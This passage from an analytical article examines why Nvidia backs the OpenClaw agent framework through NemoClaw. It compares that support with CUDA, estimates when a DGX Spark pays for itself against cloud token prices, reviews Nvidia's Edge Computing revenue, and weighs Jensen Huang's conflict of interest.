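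Nolan applies the same reasoning to open models, which lower costs for the companies that build with them while the hardware spending still goes to Nvidia. Huang told analysts in August that nearly all open models ran on Nvidia's chips. He also estimated that an agent needed 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the same model, far below the figures in his keynote.

This explanation has a problem, at least in the short term, because Nvidia can't make enough chips for its existing customers. Kress said in August that supply would probably remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal year 2028, in January 2028. Until then, another million OpenClaw users can lengthen the queue for chips or help Nvidia raise its prices, but they can't do much to increase the number of chips it sells. The benefit would come later, when supply catches up and Nvidia needs buyers for everything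 it can make.

Supporting OpenClaw is also cheap for a company of Nvidia's size. If 100 engineers worked on NemoClaw at a cost of $500,000 each, Nvidia would spend $50 million a year. With a gross margin of about 75 per cent, it would need $67 million of extra sales to cover that, which is less than 0.02 per cent of its expected revenue for the fiscal year. Nvidia could therefore have backed OpenClaw without much confidence that it would last.

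### The comparison with CUDA

Huang began his keynote with CUDA, the 20-year-old software that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for general calculations. He said his chart of how CUDA had spread described all of Nvidia's strategy.

The chart starts with the installed base, meaning all the computers that can run CUDA. A large installed base attracts developers, who write new algorithms for it. Some of these algorithms lead to breakthroughs, such as deep learning, that create new markets. Customers in those markets buy more Nvidia computers, which enlarges the installed base and attracts more developers. Huang said getting this started had taken most of the company's profits, because Nvidia put CUDA on its GeForce gaming cards long before CUDA had many uses.

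OpenClaw had attracted many developers within months, at no cost to Nvidia. If some of them invent new uses for agents, Nvidia could benefit much as it did from deep learning. Huang didn't make this comparison, but it fits his account of how the company grows.

The comparison with CUDA has a weakness, because Nvidia owns CUDA and designed it for its own chips. Moving software written in CUDA to another maker's chips takes a lot of work, whereas an OpenClaw agent can use a model running on any hardware. OpenClaw might therefore enlarge the market for AI computing without protecting Nvidia's share of it.

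Huang called Nvidia the first "vertically integrated but horizontally open" company. "Vertically integrated" means that Nvidia designs the chips, networks and software to work together, and "horizontally open" means that other companies can put these pieces into their own clouds, computers and programs. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he said Nvidia builds the whole platform and then takes it apart so that customers can buy it in the configuration they want.

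NemoClaw follows this pattern. Its code is open, it supports rival harnesses, and users can choose a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. EconoTimes notes that developers can run it in the cloud as well as on Nvidia's hardware. Someone who runs it on a rented server with Anthropic's Claude may pay Nvidia nothing directly.

The defaults and extras favour Nvidia. The setup program suggests Nemotron models, Nvidia has tuned the package for its own devices, and Sentry, the extra layer of protection, needs Nvidia's BlueField-4 processor. An owner who accepts the suggested model and wants to run it at home is likely to consider an Nvidia computer. But this is a much weaker tie than CUDA, because the owner can switch models by changing a setting.

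### A computer for the agent

An agent that checks email overnight needs a computer that stays on. Nvidia calls machines for this purpose "agent computers" and recommends DGX Spark and RTX PCs, which are ordinary computers with Nvidia graphics chips. DGX Spark is a small desktop with 128 GB of memory, which Nvidia says is enough for models with more than 120 billion parameters. According to Constellation Research, Nvidia also expects companies to build NemoClaw agents on DGX Station, a larger machine with 748 GB of memory.

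Nvidia has expanded this range since March. Rastogi (2026) announced in *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* that six manufacturers were selling RTX Spark laptops, and that Nvidia would add a way to divide the graphics chip between the owner's programs and background agents. According to Delgado, owners can now join eight DGX Sparks to run larger models, up from four at the time of GTC.

Keeping OpenClaw on doesn't take much computing power, though. If the model is in the cloud, OpenClaw can run on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer that costs a small fraction of what a Spark does. The owner needs a powerful machine only to run the model at home.

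Nvidia claims in its post that its machines run personal agents "privately and for free". The privacy claim is reasonable as long as the model stays on the machine, but "free" excludes the price of the computer. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised the list price of a DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 because memory was scarce. The price may have risen again, since IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* (2026) mentions a reported price of about $6,950.

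Whether a Spark saves money depends on how much the agent does. The estimate below uses these assumptions:

- The Spark costs $4,699 and has no resale value.
- It draws 50 watts on average, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 24 cents a day.
- A cloud model costs either $3 per million tokens, the lowest paid tier on Huang's chart, or 50 cents, a guess at the price of a small open model.
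- The model on the Spark does the work as well as the one in the cloud.

| Daily use | Tokens per day | Time to recover the cost at $3 per million | Time to recover the cost at $0.50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests like the dinner with Maria | 120,000 | 107 years | Never |
| 100 such requests | 1.2 million | 3.8 years | 36 years |
| 3 long programming jobs | 12 million | 4 months | 2.2 years |

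In the middle row, for example, the cloud would cost $3.60 a day at the higher token price. Subtracting 24 cents for electricity leaves a saving of $3.36 a day, so a $4,699 Spark would pay for itself in about 1,400 days. At $6,950, it would take 5.7 years. With ten requests a day at the lower token price, the Spark never pays for itself because its electricity costs more than the tokens.

A typical home user would therefore lose money on a Spark, while a programmer who keeps several agents busy could save a lot. The 50-cent column is probably the fairer comparison, since the alternative to a small model on a desk is a small model in the cloud. The cloud would cost even less with a provider that charges less for repeated text.

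Speed shouldn't rule out any of these uses. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) gives an average of about 105 tokens per second in one test of a small Nemotron model on a 64 GB Spark. At that rate the model could generate about nine million tokens a day, though larger models would be slower. Most of an agent's tokens are input, which a model processes faster than it generates output.

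Some people have good reasons to buy one anyway. A lawyer might not want clients' letters to leave the office. The cost is also predictable, so an agent that gets stuck overnight wastes only electricity.

But these buyers don't have to choose Nvidia. Tom's Hardware describes AMD's Gorgon Halo, a rival system with 192 GB of memory, 50% more than a Spark. OpenClaw creates demand for local computers in general, and Nvidia has to compete for that demand.

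### Sales since the keynote

Nvidia's accounts show that desktop agents can contribute little directly. Since May the company has reported two main lines of business, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing includes PCs, workstations, games consoles, cars, robots and equipment for phone networks.

| Quarter ending | Data Center revenue | Edge Computing revenue | Edge share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
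| April 2026 | $75 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $89 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

Edge Computing is growing, but more slowly than the rest of Nvidia. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing, reports that Edge Computing grew 42 per cent over the year, compared with 110 per cent for data centres. The previous quarter, Nvidia reported 27 per cent growth for Edge Computing. The new laptops may have helped speed up growth in the autumn, but cars or workstations may have done so too.

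Interest in OpenClaw peaked during the quarter that ended in April. Kress attributed that quarter's growth partly to strong workstation demand, and said consumer demand had fallen modestly because memory and computers cost more. Some of those workstations may run OpenClaw, but she didn't say so. On the same call, Huang mentioned OpenClaw only as an example of a harness, alongside Hermes, Claude Code and Codex. In August he said that DGX Spark was "doing great", without giving a number.

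Even very high sales of the Spark would add little to Nvidia's revenue. A million sold in one quarter would bring in at most $4.7 billion at the list price, about 4 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October. Kress said that a one-gigawatt data centre with Vera Rubin equipment represents about $40 billion for Nvidia, which equals the list price of about 8.5 million Sparks.

If OpenClaw affects Nvidia's income, it does so mainly through data centres. A busy agent in the cloud uses both ordinary processors and graphics chips, and in May Huang imagined billions of agents, each with the equivalent of its own PC. That would be an enormous market. But coding agents, search engines and company chatbots add to the same demand, and Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of it comes from programs like OpenClaw.

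### Advice from an interested party

Huang had a clear conflict of interest when he told every company to adopt an agent strategy. He ran Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for AI, and was one of its largest shareholders. Agents use far more computing than chatbots, and a company that followed his advice would probably buy from Nvidia, directly or through a cloud provider.

The advice could still be right, since Nvidia gets orders from almost every large AI developer and may know better than anyone where the valuable opportunities are. Companies whose main business isn't selling AI chips, including Red Hat and Tencent, have also put work into OpenClaw. They have their own interests, but those don't depend on agents using as many tokens as possible.

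Huang's conflict of interest matters little for claims anyone can check, such as how many stars OpenClaw has or what OpenShell's code does. It matters much more for his forecasts of demand and his claim that every company needs agents, which outsiders can't easily test. Nvidia also has less reason to care which harness wins than whether companies use agents at all, so Huang's choice of OpenClaw over a rival is less suspect than his confidence that everyone needs something like it.

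A serious breach could frighten companies away from agents for years, so Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to make containment work. But it also has a reason to call the software safe too early, because companies that are waiting for better protection aren't running agents. A buyer in March would therefore have done better to trust the warning in Nvidia's instructions for the software than Huang's description of it as "enterprise ready".
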